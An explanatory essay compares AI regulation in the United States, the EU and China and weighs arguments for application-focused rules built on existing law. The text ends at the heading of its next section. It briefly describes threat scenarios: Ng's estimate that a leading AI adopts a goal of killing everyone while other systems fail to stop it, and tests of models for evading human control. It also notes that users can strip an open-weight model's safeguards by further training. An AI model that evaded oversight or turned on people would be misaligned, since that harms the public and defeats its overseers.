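# Harmonising AI regulation across the United States, the EU and China: the case for application-focused rules built on existing law

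## How the United States, the EU and China regulate AI today

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the body of law that governs how companies build, sell and use AI. The United States, the European Union and China each have their own rules, which overlap only in part, so a developer who sells in all three markets has to comply with three sets. Harmonisation means making those rules the same, or similar enough that one compliance effort satisfies all of them. One proposal is to regulate the uses of AI sector by sector, through the laws that already govern medical devices, vehicles, credit, hiring and consumer products, and then to align those laws across borders. Other proposals are to place the duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI, to pass one AI law for the whole economy, or to leave each country to its own rules.

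None of the three jurisdictions follows any of these plans in pure form. The EU has one large law that mostly classifies AI by use, with separate rules for powerful models. The United States relies on older federal statutes and a growing number of state laws, which the president is trying to cut back. China issues new rules each time a new kind of AI service worries its regulators.

### One chatbot, many uses

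The AI model behind a chatbot is a trained program, chiefly a very large set of numbers called weights. A model alone is of little use to a customer, so the company adds a chat window, stored data and filters that block some requests. The result is an AI system, a working product. The application, or use, is the task that the system performs in a particular setting. Identical weights can be used in chatbots that rebook an airline's passengers, rank job applicants for a recruiter, help a clinic by suggesting what a rash might be, or play the part of a friend to a lonely user.

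A model that can be used in many different products is called a general-purpose AI model. If its maker lets anyone download, run and alter the weights, it is also an open-weight model, and the maker then cannot see most of what people do with it. Under EU law, the provider is the company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the company that uses the system in its own work. The recruiter is a deployer. The applicant is neither, and has no say in which chatbot reads the application.

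Application-focused rules impose duties according to how AI is used, so a recruiter's chatbot carries more duties than an airline's. Developer-level rules impose duties on whoever builds a powerful model, regardless of how it is later used. Laws also differ in scope. A horizontal law covers AI in every sector, while a sectoral law covers one field, such as banking or medical devices, and that field's regulator enforces it. These two distinctions are independent, though people often confuse them. A horizontal law can still sort AI systems by use, as the EU's does.

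Legal rules also differ in when they apply. Some apply before sale. A medical device, for instance, has to pass a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. The maker usually meets them by following a technical standard, an agreed specification for products of that kind. Liability applies after harm, when an injured person sues and a court decides who pays. In China's first case over a false answer from a generative AI service, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service, not a product, and held that the provider's liability depends on fault, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Other duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, apply for as long as the product is in use.

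### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages since then, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text article by article. Under that text, the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is for use inside it, so an American recruiter that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Lyon is within its scope. The Act exempts systems solely for military or national security purposes, systems solely for scientific research, and free and open-source systems that don't belong to one of the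 regulated tiers.

Those tiers range from bans to almost no duties. At the top, the Act prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring. Below that are high-risk AI systems, which carry the heaviest continuing duties. A system is high-risk if it has a use on the Act's list, which covers specified tasks in employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and some other areas, or if it is a product, or the safety part of a product, that EU safety law already regulates. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. A lower tier carries only transparency duties. Providers must make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. For AI systems outside these tiers, the Act imposes hardly any duties beyond a general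 one on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by application, but it regulates general-purpose models at the developer level. These models have their own tier of duties, which apply when a provider places a model on the EU market, before anyone has decided how it will be used.

A system's risk tier under the Act depends heavily on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the chatbot's maker advertises it for screening job applicants, the maker is offering a product for a listed use. If the maker advertises a general assistant and a recruiter uses it for screening without telling anyone, the sales material will give a regulator little evidence that screening was the intended purpose. The Act has a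 separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that departs from the intended purpose in ways a provider could expect.

In 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable and some of its contents through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament voted on it on 16 June (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) considers the delay to the high-risk duties its most consequential change. For listed uses, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), one cause of the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which meant companies would have had to prove compliance before the specifications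 they needed were finished.

Systems for a listed use that are already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless they are substantially modified afterwards. A change is substantial under the Act if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. That test was developed for products that rarely change. A chatbot's provider may replace the underlying model several times a year, so the usefulness of the exemption will depend on whether each replacement counts as substantial. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not they are modified.

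Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Systems new to the market since that date have also had to mark synthetic content, and older ones have had to do so since 2 December 2026. Two new bans took effect that same December day, on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Orrick notes that the bans cover not only "nudifier" apps but also any system for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible because its provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A general chatbot that can draw pictures therefore needs working filters to stay legal, so a rule about one use affects the design of a general product.

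National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, supervise most AI systems in the EU. The Omnibus made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot sold by the company that developed its model. If an airline buys access to the same model and builds its own assistant, a national authority supervises that assistant.

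The Act also combines with EU product law in two ways. For one group of products, including cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and sectoral law is supposed to incorporate the AI requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group. For the remaining products, both sets of rules apply, but the Commission may now lift duties under the Act where sectoral law protects people equally well. The amended text gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties, though Orrick's summary gives a deadline one year later.

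The delay makes the three jurisdictions harder to compare. The world's largest body of application-focused AI rules is already law, but no company has to follow it for at least another year. So far, evidence of what those rules cost or prevent can come only from companies' preparations and from forecasts.

### The United States

Congress has never passed a general AI statute, so federal law applies to a chatbot's maker mainly when a product or practice falls under a statute that an agency already enforces. The Food and Drug Administration handles AI in medical imaging as part of its work on medical devices. A clinic's chatbot may also count as a medical device, while an airline's chatbot running on the same weights clearly does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has warned companies that false claims about what their AI can do are deceptive in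 the ordinary legal sense.

Where Congress has legislated on AI, it has targeted a single harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. The EU's new ban addresses the same abuse but binds the company that supplies the image generator, whereas the American law binds the people who post the images and the sites that host them. Good filters in the generator do much to satisfy the EU rule, but they do not help a platform comply with the American law if it is slow to remove images.

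The states have been much busier. HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* gives the administration's count: more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. Those are bills, not laws, and many bills go nowhere, but the laws that have passed are varied enough:

- New York City has since July 2023 allowed employers to use automated hiring tools only after an independent audit for bias.
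- Utah has since May 2024 made companies liable if they fail to disclose generative AI where consumer-protection law requires it.
- Texas has since 1 January 2026 banned AI systems that their makers intend to incite violence or self-harm, or to discriminate unlawfully.

California and New York have also passed laws on the developers of the largest models. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law on high-risk systems, which had been the broadest of any state's, with a narrower one. Depending on the law, the duty falls on the employer, the seller or the builder of the model. The recruiter's chatbot, for example, needs an audit in New York City, while in Texas its legality would depend on what its maker intended it to do.

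President Donald Trump set out to reduce this variety with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on 11 December 2025. He argued that fifty regimes make compliance harder, above all for start-ups, that some states push companies to build ideological bias into models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a statute or a valid federal regulation, and a president cannot create either by signature alone. The order therefore does not itself cancel any state law and works indirectly.

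Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally interfere with commerce between states. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on that list were to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The Federal Communications Commission was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FTC was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output.

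The last part of the order called for draft legislation that would create a single national framework and override conflicting state laws. Trump told his advisers not to propose, in the draft, overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most matters of data-centre infrastructure, or the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only the proposed legislation, although summaries often present them as general exemptions. The order contains no matching exception for the task force's lawsuits.

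The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Congress had already resisted overriding the states, with the Senate voting 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Trump's order stays in place, and because he keeps his veto, any federal standard would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A company planning for 2027 has to assume that state law continues, without knowing which state laws will survive in court.

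American documents have become harder to search because federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", under an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026.

### China

China has no comprehensive AI law either. Its regulators start from three general statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and add a set of administrative measures whenever a particular technology begins to cause concern. Legal 500 calls this a "small-incision" approach. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and online content, has led most of the work. These are the main measures in force, with dates from Legal 500 and from the law firm Latham & Watkins:

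| In force since | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Explain the algorithm; let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| 2023 | Synthetic media, such as face swaps and cloned voices | Verify users' real names; identify synthetic content |
| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Use lawful training data; prevent unlawful content; handle complaints |
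| 1 September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| March 2026 | Ethics review (trial rules) | Set up an ethics committee; send some high-risk projects to outside experts |
| 15 July 2026 | Human-like companions | Disclose that the service is AI; guard against emotional dependency; protect minors |

Several of these rules are linked by a filing requirement. A provider whose service has what the rules call public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration and undergo a security assessment. Providers of generative AI services that meet this description must file before launch. The description is broad, and it would be hard to argue that a chatbot open to the whole Chinese public falls outside it. The generative AI measures do not cover research that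 the public cannot access, so a company may train a model in China without filing under them. The duty arises when it opens the service to the public. Like conformity assessment, the filing requirement applies before sale, but it covers what the chatbot might say about politics as much as whether it is safe to use. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national enforcement campaign whose main targets included missing filings, poor labelling and weak control of training data.

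China's rules on AI companions show how finely its regulators can divide one technology by use. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. According to Legal 500, customer-service bots and learning assistants that do not do this are exempt, so the rules cover a model that plays a friend but not the same model used as an airline's chatbot. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), providers may not encourage self-harm, cater to users excessively, foster addiction or use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions. The usual bans on content that threatens state security also apply. Providers may not offer virtual relatives or partners to minors, and they must step in when a user shows extreme distress,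 if necessary by calling an emergency contact. A companion service that reaches certain thresholds, such as a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator.

*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that two of China's best-known chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, would close their personalised agents on 15 July, the day these rules began. Given the timing, compliance was probably part of the reason, but it is hard to tell how large a part. Doubao's explanation was a product adjustment, and one industry observer thought the companies also wanted to stop spending on features that earned little.

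China's ethics rules are less clearly focused on applications, because they bind universities, research institutes and companies during research and development, before there is a product. Outside experts must review three kinds of project: systems combining human and machine that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models able to mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk. These categories still refer to effects on people rather than model size, but the duty falls on the developer.

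China has issued mostly guidance on AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes a document of 8 May 2026 from the Cyberspace Administration and two other bodies, which names 19 typical uses and calls for standards and safety. It is a policy statement and creates no penalties. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a more general document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards, does not bind companies either. It reached version 3.0 in September 2026, according to Wagner and Lindblad's *AI Safety in China*.

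On 6 November 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent already installed (Zhou, 2026, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*). Such devices already need a network access licence before they go on sale in China. According to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), testing for the licence will now include checks of how the agent works with the device, and the maker must also assess the risk that criminals could use the device for fraud. Each agent should carry a unique identity code. If the maker changes the device in a major way after licensing, it must report the change to the ministry and have the device tested again. Neither report gives a starting date. Of all the Chinese rules, this one comes closest to the proposal for application-focused regulation through existing law, because the ministry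 added AI to the tests for a licence it already controlled.

Other rules were still drafts in mid-2026. The Cyberspace Administration invited comments until 2 August 2026 on a revision of the basic rules for internet information services, which date from 2000. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that the revision would require official approval for every such service and add provisions on AI. Rules on digital humans, the computer-generated presenters and performers common in Chinese online video, were also in draft.

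China may add a comprehensive law to these measures. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told a press conference that China would speed up work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) adds that Wang also promised further laws on data, computing power and algorithms and on important areas of use. This suggests that a general law would supplement the targeted measures rather than replace them. The State Council, China's cabinet, had put comprehensive AI legislation in its work plan in May, but by the middle of the year the government had published no draft. Scholars have written several. One, from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities, which would bring China much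 closer to the European model. It is unknown whether the government will adopt these ideas, so anyone aligning the three regimes has to allow for a Chinese system that may look quite different in a few years.

For now, several bodies share enforcement in China. The Cyberspace Administration handles filing and content, the industry ministry handles devices, the market regulator deals with misleading claims and unfair competition, and the police pursue fraud. The drug and financial regulators cover AI in their own fields, much as their American counterparts do.

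| | Who is regulated | What triggers a duty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers and deployers of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models | A banned practice; contact with users or synthetic output; a listed use (from 2 December 2027); a regulated product (from 2 August 2028); for general-purpose models, placing the model on the EU market | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for general-purpose models, for systems built on the provider's own model and for AI in the largest platforms |
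| United States, federal | Whoever makes, sells or uses something that an existing statute covers | The product or practice, such as a medical device or a deceptive claim | Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the FTC; courts |
| United States, states and cities | Employers, sellers or model developers, depending on the law | Varies: an automated hiring tool, a failure to disclose AI, a harmful intent, the scale of a model | State and city authorities; courts |
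| China | Providers of online AI services; device makers; research bodies for ethics review | Offering a given type of service to the public; influence on public opinion; number of users; sale of a device with an agent installed | The Cyberspace Administration, with the industry ministry, the market regulator, the police and sector regulators |

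## The case for regulating applications through existing law

Supporters of application-focused rules want the law to regulate a clinic that uses a chatbot to identify rashes, but not the company that trained the chatbot's model. They include academics, investors, software entrepreneurs and some of the largest AI companies, and most of them earn money from AI. Their reasons differ, and several support only part of the proposal.

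### The electric motor

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs AI Fund, a venture firm that starts AI companies. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in late 2023, he compared AI to the electric motor. Motors have so many uses that a regulator can hardly assess them in general, but anyone can list what might go wrong with a blender or an electric car. Similarly, Ng argued, until engineers have built a model into a product for, say, medical diagnosis, a regulator can't decide what the product should achieve or which claims about it would be false.

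Ng argued against rules that sort models by the amount of computation used to train them. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so he would regulate medical devices and weapons rather than horsepower. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) used the same comparison to criticise SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. As Ng read it, the bill could have made the developer of a large model liable when someone else used the model to cause, for example, $500 million of damage. If a similar law applied to motors, he wrote, manufacturers would close or build motors too small to be useful, which would eliminate dialysis machines as well as guided bombs.

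The proposal is to regulate applications, with stricter rules for those that reach more people, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100. China's user thresholds for AI companions already work this way.

The comparison is persuasive for hiring or lending, where the harm depends on what a company does with the model's output. It is weaker as a general principle, because the United States and the EU both set efficiency standards for motors themselves. They do so because an inefficient motor wastes electricity in whatever machine it drives. A model can likewise have faults that affect every product built on it.

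Ng credits the idea that safety is a property of applications to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who state it more carefully than he does. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails people a link to a malicious page. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners. But they allowed exceptions. For example, they said developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also said their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents than to deliberate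 misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting.

Ng's case also depends on an estimate of risk, which the motor comparison does not provide. In his Senate statement, he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a century at about one in ten million. He reached this figure through a calculation he called hypothetical, multiplying three guesses: 0.1% that a leading system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone, 1% that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it, and 1% that it gains the means to do so. The second guess is especially fragile because companies train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one could easily be present in the others. If the true figure is much higher, rules about products such as blenders or medical devices would not address that risk.

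### Uses that nobody can list and weights that nobody can recall

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research company Answer.AI, argued that the maker of a model cannot guarantee that people will use it harmlessly, just as the maker of a web browser or calculator cannot (quoted in Willison, 2024). If the law makes toolmakers liable anyway, he argued, only large companies with legal departments will make tools. He wanted strict rules for AI in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

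Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) also consider general-purpose AI a poor target for regulation, because people can adapt one model to many fields, so rules on the model may miss where the risk arises. They add that such systems are hard to evaluate reliably. This difficulty counts against any scheme that requires a model to pass a test before release.

Jérémie Harris, who advises governments on AI risk, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, he said that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT. Harris therefore thought that regulating use by use would fail to keep up with the most extreme risks, and that lawmakers had to address the model as well. Because uses are hard to foresee, it is unfair to hold a developer responsible for everything that customers do, but a legislature that lists high-risk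 uses has to foresee them too.

Open-weight models are also hard to control because no court order can bring back copies of the weights once a company has published them. Users can remove safeguards by training the model further, and Ng said there was no known defence against this. Supporters of application-focused rules infer that controls on published models are futile and that the law should concentrate on what people do with them. This holds for models that are already public, but the fact that release can't be undone is a reason to check other models before they are released.

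### Punishing conduct and regulating uses

"Regulate use, not development" can mean two things. A government can enforce its general laws against fraud, discrimination and injury, whatever tool the offender used. A recruiter would then break the law if its chatbot discriminated against applicants. Or the government can add special duties for AI in certain uses, as the EU does for its high-risk list. New York City's rule is of this second kind, and it requires the recruiter to have a bias audit even if the chatbot treats everyone fairly.

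Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) for rules on how people use AI. He pointed out that people who attack someone with a hammer are liable under the law, but no special rules govern how companies make hammers. He considered the internet a closer precedent, because American lawmakers left its technical protocols, such as those behind email and websites, unregulated and held people responsible for what they did with them. Perault concluded that governments mostly need to enforce existing laws, though prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to coordinate better. He also argued that rules on development would burden start-ups more than large companies.

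a16z invests in start-ups, including AI companies, and its funds would benefit from a law that made models cheaper to build. Its claim about start-ups therefore needs evidence from other sources, though this financial interest is no reason to dismiss the argument.

The hammer analogy also oversimplifies the problem. When someone is hit with a hammer, the victim knows it and prosecutors usually know who did it. But an applicant ranked 400th by a chatbot may never learn that a machine was involved. A conduct rule helps only if someone notices the harm and can prove who caused it, and a use rule can require the records needed to prove it.

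In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, Ng praised two American measures that regulate conduct. The Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews applies whether a person or a machine wrote the review. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that passed the Senate in 2024, would impose civil penalties for making and distributing sexual deepfakes without consent, whether the offender used an AI model or Microsoft Paint.

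Dean Ball, an American policy writer, contrasted regulating uses of AI with regulating human conduct in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024). He used the example of a demonstration in which an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked ChatGPT to guess his emotions. The EU AI Act prohibits AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball saw no reason to forbid software from reading a pupil's face when any teacher may lawfully do so. He thought that a regulator who focused on uses would have to worry about everything a general-purpose model might do, whereas standards for human conduct change slowly.

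Ball's example can be answered, because a teacher looks at one face at a time and forgets most of what she sees, while software can watch thirty pupils all day and keep a record. Legislators may reasonably forbid the software and still let teachers observe their pupils, which requires a rule about AI. But Ball was right that the two approaches are easy to confuse. He was replying in part to an objection that use rules often reach further than rules on the technology itself, and he accepted that this was true of the EU's use rules. A year later he had moved towards developer-level rules for the most advanced models. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a statute aimed at large AI developers instead of at models or uses.

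John deVadoss, a software entrepreneur and former Microsoft employee, proposed detailed rules for the use of AI in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2026. He would sort uses into five tiers, with duties attached to them, and would not regulate the publication of models.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General consumer use | Open-ended chat, creative writing | Disclose that it is AI; publish a policy on acceptable use; keep the product from slipping into riskier uses |
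| Low-risk assistance | Drafting, summarising | Simple disclosure; basic care with data |
| Decisions about individuals | Sorting job applicants, screening for benefits or loans | Document the risks; keep a human in charge; record the model's origin and tests |
| Safety-critical use | Clinical decisions, critical infrastructure | Test for the specific use before sale; monitor; report incidents |
| Hazardous functions | Faking a voice to defeat a security check | Limit to licensed facilities and verified operators; ban tools whose main purpose is unlawful |

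The recruiter's chatbot would belong to the third tier and the clinic's to the fourth, even if both ran on identical weights. For enforcement, deVadoss would rely on businesses that a commercial AI product can hardly avoid. An app store can refuse to list a product that lacks the required documents, a cloud provider can withhold computing power, a payment company can cut off revenue, and an insurer can refuse cover. With their help, a regulator would not have to find every small operator itself. Enforcement would be weaker against someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and charges nothing, because that person may need none of these services.

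The tiers follow the EU's practice of sorting uses by risk. The reliance on intermediaries is closer to China's approach, in which the government holds online platforms responsible for what they carry. In China this comes with controls on political content, which American free-speech law would rule out.

The fifth tier of the most detailed scheme for regulating use is a rule on capability. To decide whether a product belongs there, a regulator has to assess what it can do before anyone has used it. A general voice model can read audiobooks and can also imitate a bank's customer, so the restriction would affect how its developer builds and releases it. Licensing the operators would achieve little if the weights were already public, and supporters of regulating use make the same objection to controls on models.

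Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to judging AI by its capabilities at all. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) observed that every person could commit a crime, and that society responds by punishing acts, assigning liability and supervising risky work. He criticised the EU's conformity assessment because it takes place before sale, when nobody can predict how an AI agent will use a tool that does not exist yet. He proposed an "AI Safety Management System", in which independent assessors keep monitoring how deployed systems behave. Duties would grow with a system's autonomy and impact, and companies that monitor in good faith and fix faults quickly would receive legal protection.

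Stoica co-founded Databricks and Anyscale, which sell software for building AI, and Arena, which evaluates AI models. His plan would increase demand for the kind of work Arena does.

Stoica's comparison with people supports his case less than it seems to. A test before release is more like a driving test than like prison, and he accepts such tests as a baseline. His principles are also in tension. He wants regulation to forbid AI only from doing what is already illegal for humans, but he also proposes continuous independent assessment, which nobody must undergo merely for being able to break the law. In practice, this would create new duties for AI. His doubts about approval before sale also apply to medical-device law as much as to the AI Act.

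### Code as protected speech

American supporters also make a constitutional argument. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes, and federal courts have treated computer code as a form of expression. The leading cases concerned encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. DeVadoss argues that a law requiring a licence to publish AI models would therefore be vulnerable in court.

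A ruling of 12 February 2026 has weakened this argument. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, sued over New Jersey's restrictions on distributing them. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the claim that all code is protected speech and upheld the dismissal of the case. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the judges created a five-factor test for deciding which code qualifies. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling still helps technology companies somewhat, because the court confirmed that code can be protected if it is expressive enough, and faulted Defense Distributed for offering too few facts to prove that its code was.

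The law remains unsettled. In April, the Third Circuit declined to revisit its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates something, or whether the code must show further signs of expression.

Model weights seem hard to classify as expressive under any test. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but weights are billions of numbers that a training process produces and no human reads. Even if weights did count as protected speech, the government could still regulate what they do when it has a strong enough reason. The free-speech argument also applies mainly to publishing weights, and much less to a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access to a chatbot.

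Free-speech law can also obstruct rules on how AI is used. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* warns that a disclosure duty may be unconstitutional if it is unduly burdensome or requires more than factual information. Several of the duties in deVadoss's tiers require disclosure.

### Regulators who already know the risks

The case for existing law rests mainly on agencies' expertise. According to Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argued that the US road-safety agency should handle AI in cars, the aviation agency AI in planes, and the Food and Drug Administration AI in things people consume. Huang doubted that anyone could know enough to govern all AI at once. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train large models, so it would lose from rules that limited training. Fortune (2026) reported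 that by June 2026 Huang accepted that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards, with national security a priority.

Older statutes already regulate some AI applications. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the 1996 US health-privacy law, which limits what an AI tool may do with patient data although its drafters were not thinking of AI.

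Existing law includes more than conduct law, however. Oversight of the clinic's chatbot by the Food and Drug Administration would mean checks before sale, which Perault's hammer would never face. People who favour such oversight and people who favour relying on conduct law agree only in wanting no new regime for AI.

Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* is the fullest statement of the sectoral view. It notes that no single law regulates mathematics or biology, and advises governments to begin with the regulators who know each field, such as health agencies for medical devices and energy regulators for power grids. These agencies would add AI to their existing reviews and hold machines and people to the same standard for the same task. The organisation that deploys an AI system would assess its risks, because only that organisation knows the setting. This is sensible for a hospital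 with a compliance department, but it would also move work and legal risk from companies like Google to their customers.

Google also wanted rules and technical standards to operate across borders. Sectoral rules should be easier to harmonise, because countries can agree more easily on what makes a medical device safe than on which models to permit. Regulators in Washington, Brussels and Beijing all want a skin-cancer detector to find cancers and raise few false alarms. They do not agree on what a chatbot may tell the public about the Chinese government, and a rule on general-purpose models in China can hardly avoid that question.

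The reasoning works for medical devices but not for every application, because agreement depends on whether governments want the same result. Governments disagree about hiring tools because they disagree about discrimination, and about AI companions because they disagree about how far the state should protect adults from themselves. Some properties of models may be easier to agree on, since no government wants a model to give a stranger expert help with a nerve agent.

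### Three separate claims

The proposal to harmonise AI rules through existing law on applications holds that governments should not impose duties on companies merely for building or publishing models, should use the laws and agencies they already have, and should align their rules across borders, application by application. Each argument above supports some of these three claims but does not settle the others.

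| Argument | Leave models alone | Use existing law | Align by application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety depends on the application | Yes, for harms that depend on the setting | No: a new law could also target applications | No |
| Builders cannot foresee every use | Yes, against liability for customers' acts; no, against all testing | Supports conduct rules over lists of uses | No |
| Nobody can recall released weights | Yes, after release; before release it favours checks | No | No |
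| Code is speech | Partly, for publication in the United States | No | No |
| Sector regulators know their risks | No: they could work alongside a model regulator | Yes | Indirectly, if the regulators already cooperate |
| Countries agree more easily on products | No | No | Yes, where they want the same result |

People who accept that existing law should govern AI applications often reject the claim that it is enough for the most advanced models. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google still prefers existing law for everyday applications, amended where necessary, but cites recent advances in cybersecurity and biology as a reason to treat the most advanced models separately. It proposes an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would set standards for these models and verify developers' safety practices before release. Google also suggests that other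 countries automatically accept this body's verification, which would mean mutual recognition at the level of the model rather than harmonisation by application.

Even a16z supports some oversight of models themselves. Its December 2025 roadmap would have developers of powerful base models disclose basic facts, such as the release date, the period the training data covers and the intended uses. Under the roadmap, a federal office could also test models for dangerous capabilities, including helping with biological attacks and evading human control. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a January 2026 discussion, members of the firm argued for focusing on harmful uses until policymakers better understand the additional risks of AI. Their preference for regulating uses is therefore provisional, and better evidence that the models themselves are dangerous would count against it.

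The White House comes closer to the first two claims. According to University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the March 2026 recommendations would bar states from regulating model development or holding developers liable for other people's misuse, but would let them keep their consumer-protection powers. Congress would create no new AI regulator. The plan does not depend on what the EU or China does. The EU accepts the focus on use but does not rely on existing law alone.

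A government can therefore adopt parts of the proposal without the rest. It could leave the clinic's chatbot to its medical-device regulator, accept foreign tests of that chatbot, and still require the developer of the underlying model to check whether that model helps people make weapons.

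## The case for regulating models and the companies that build them

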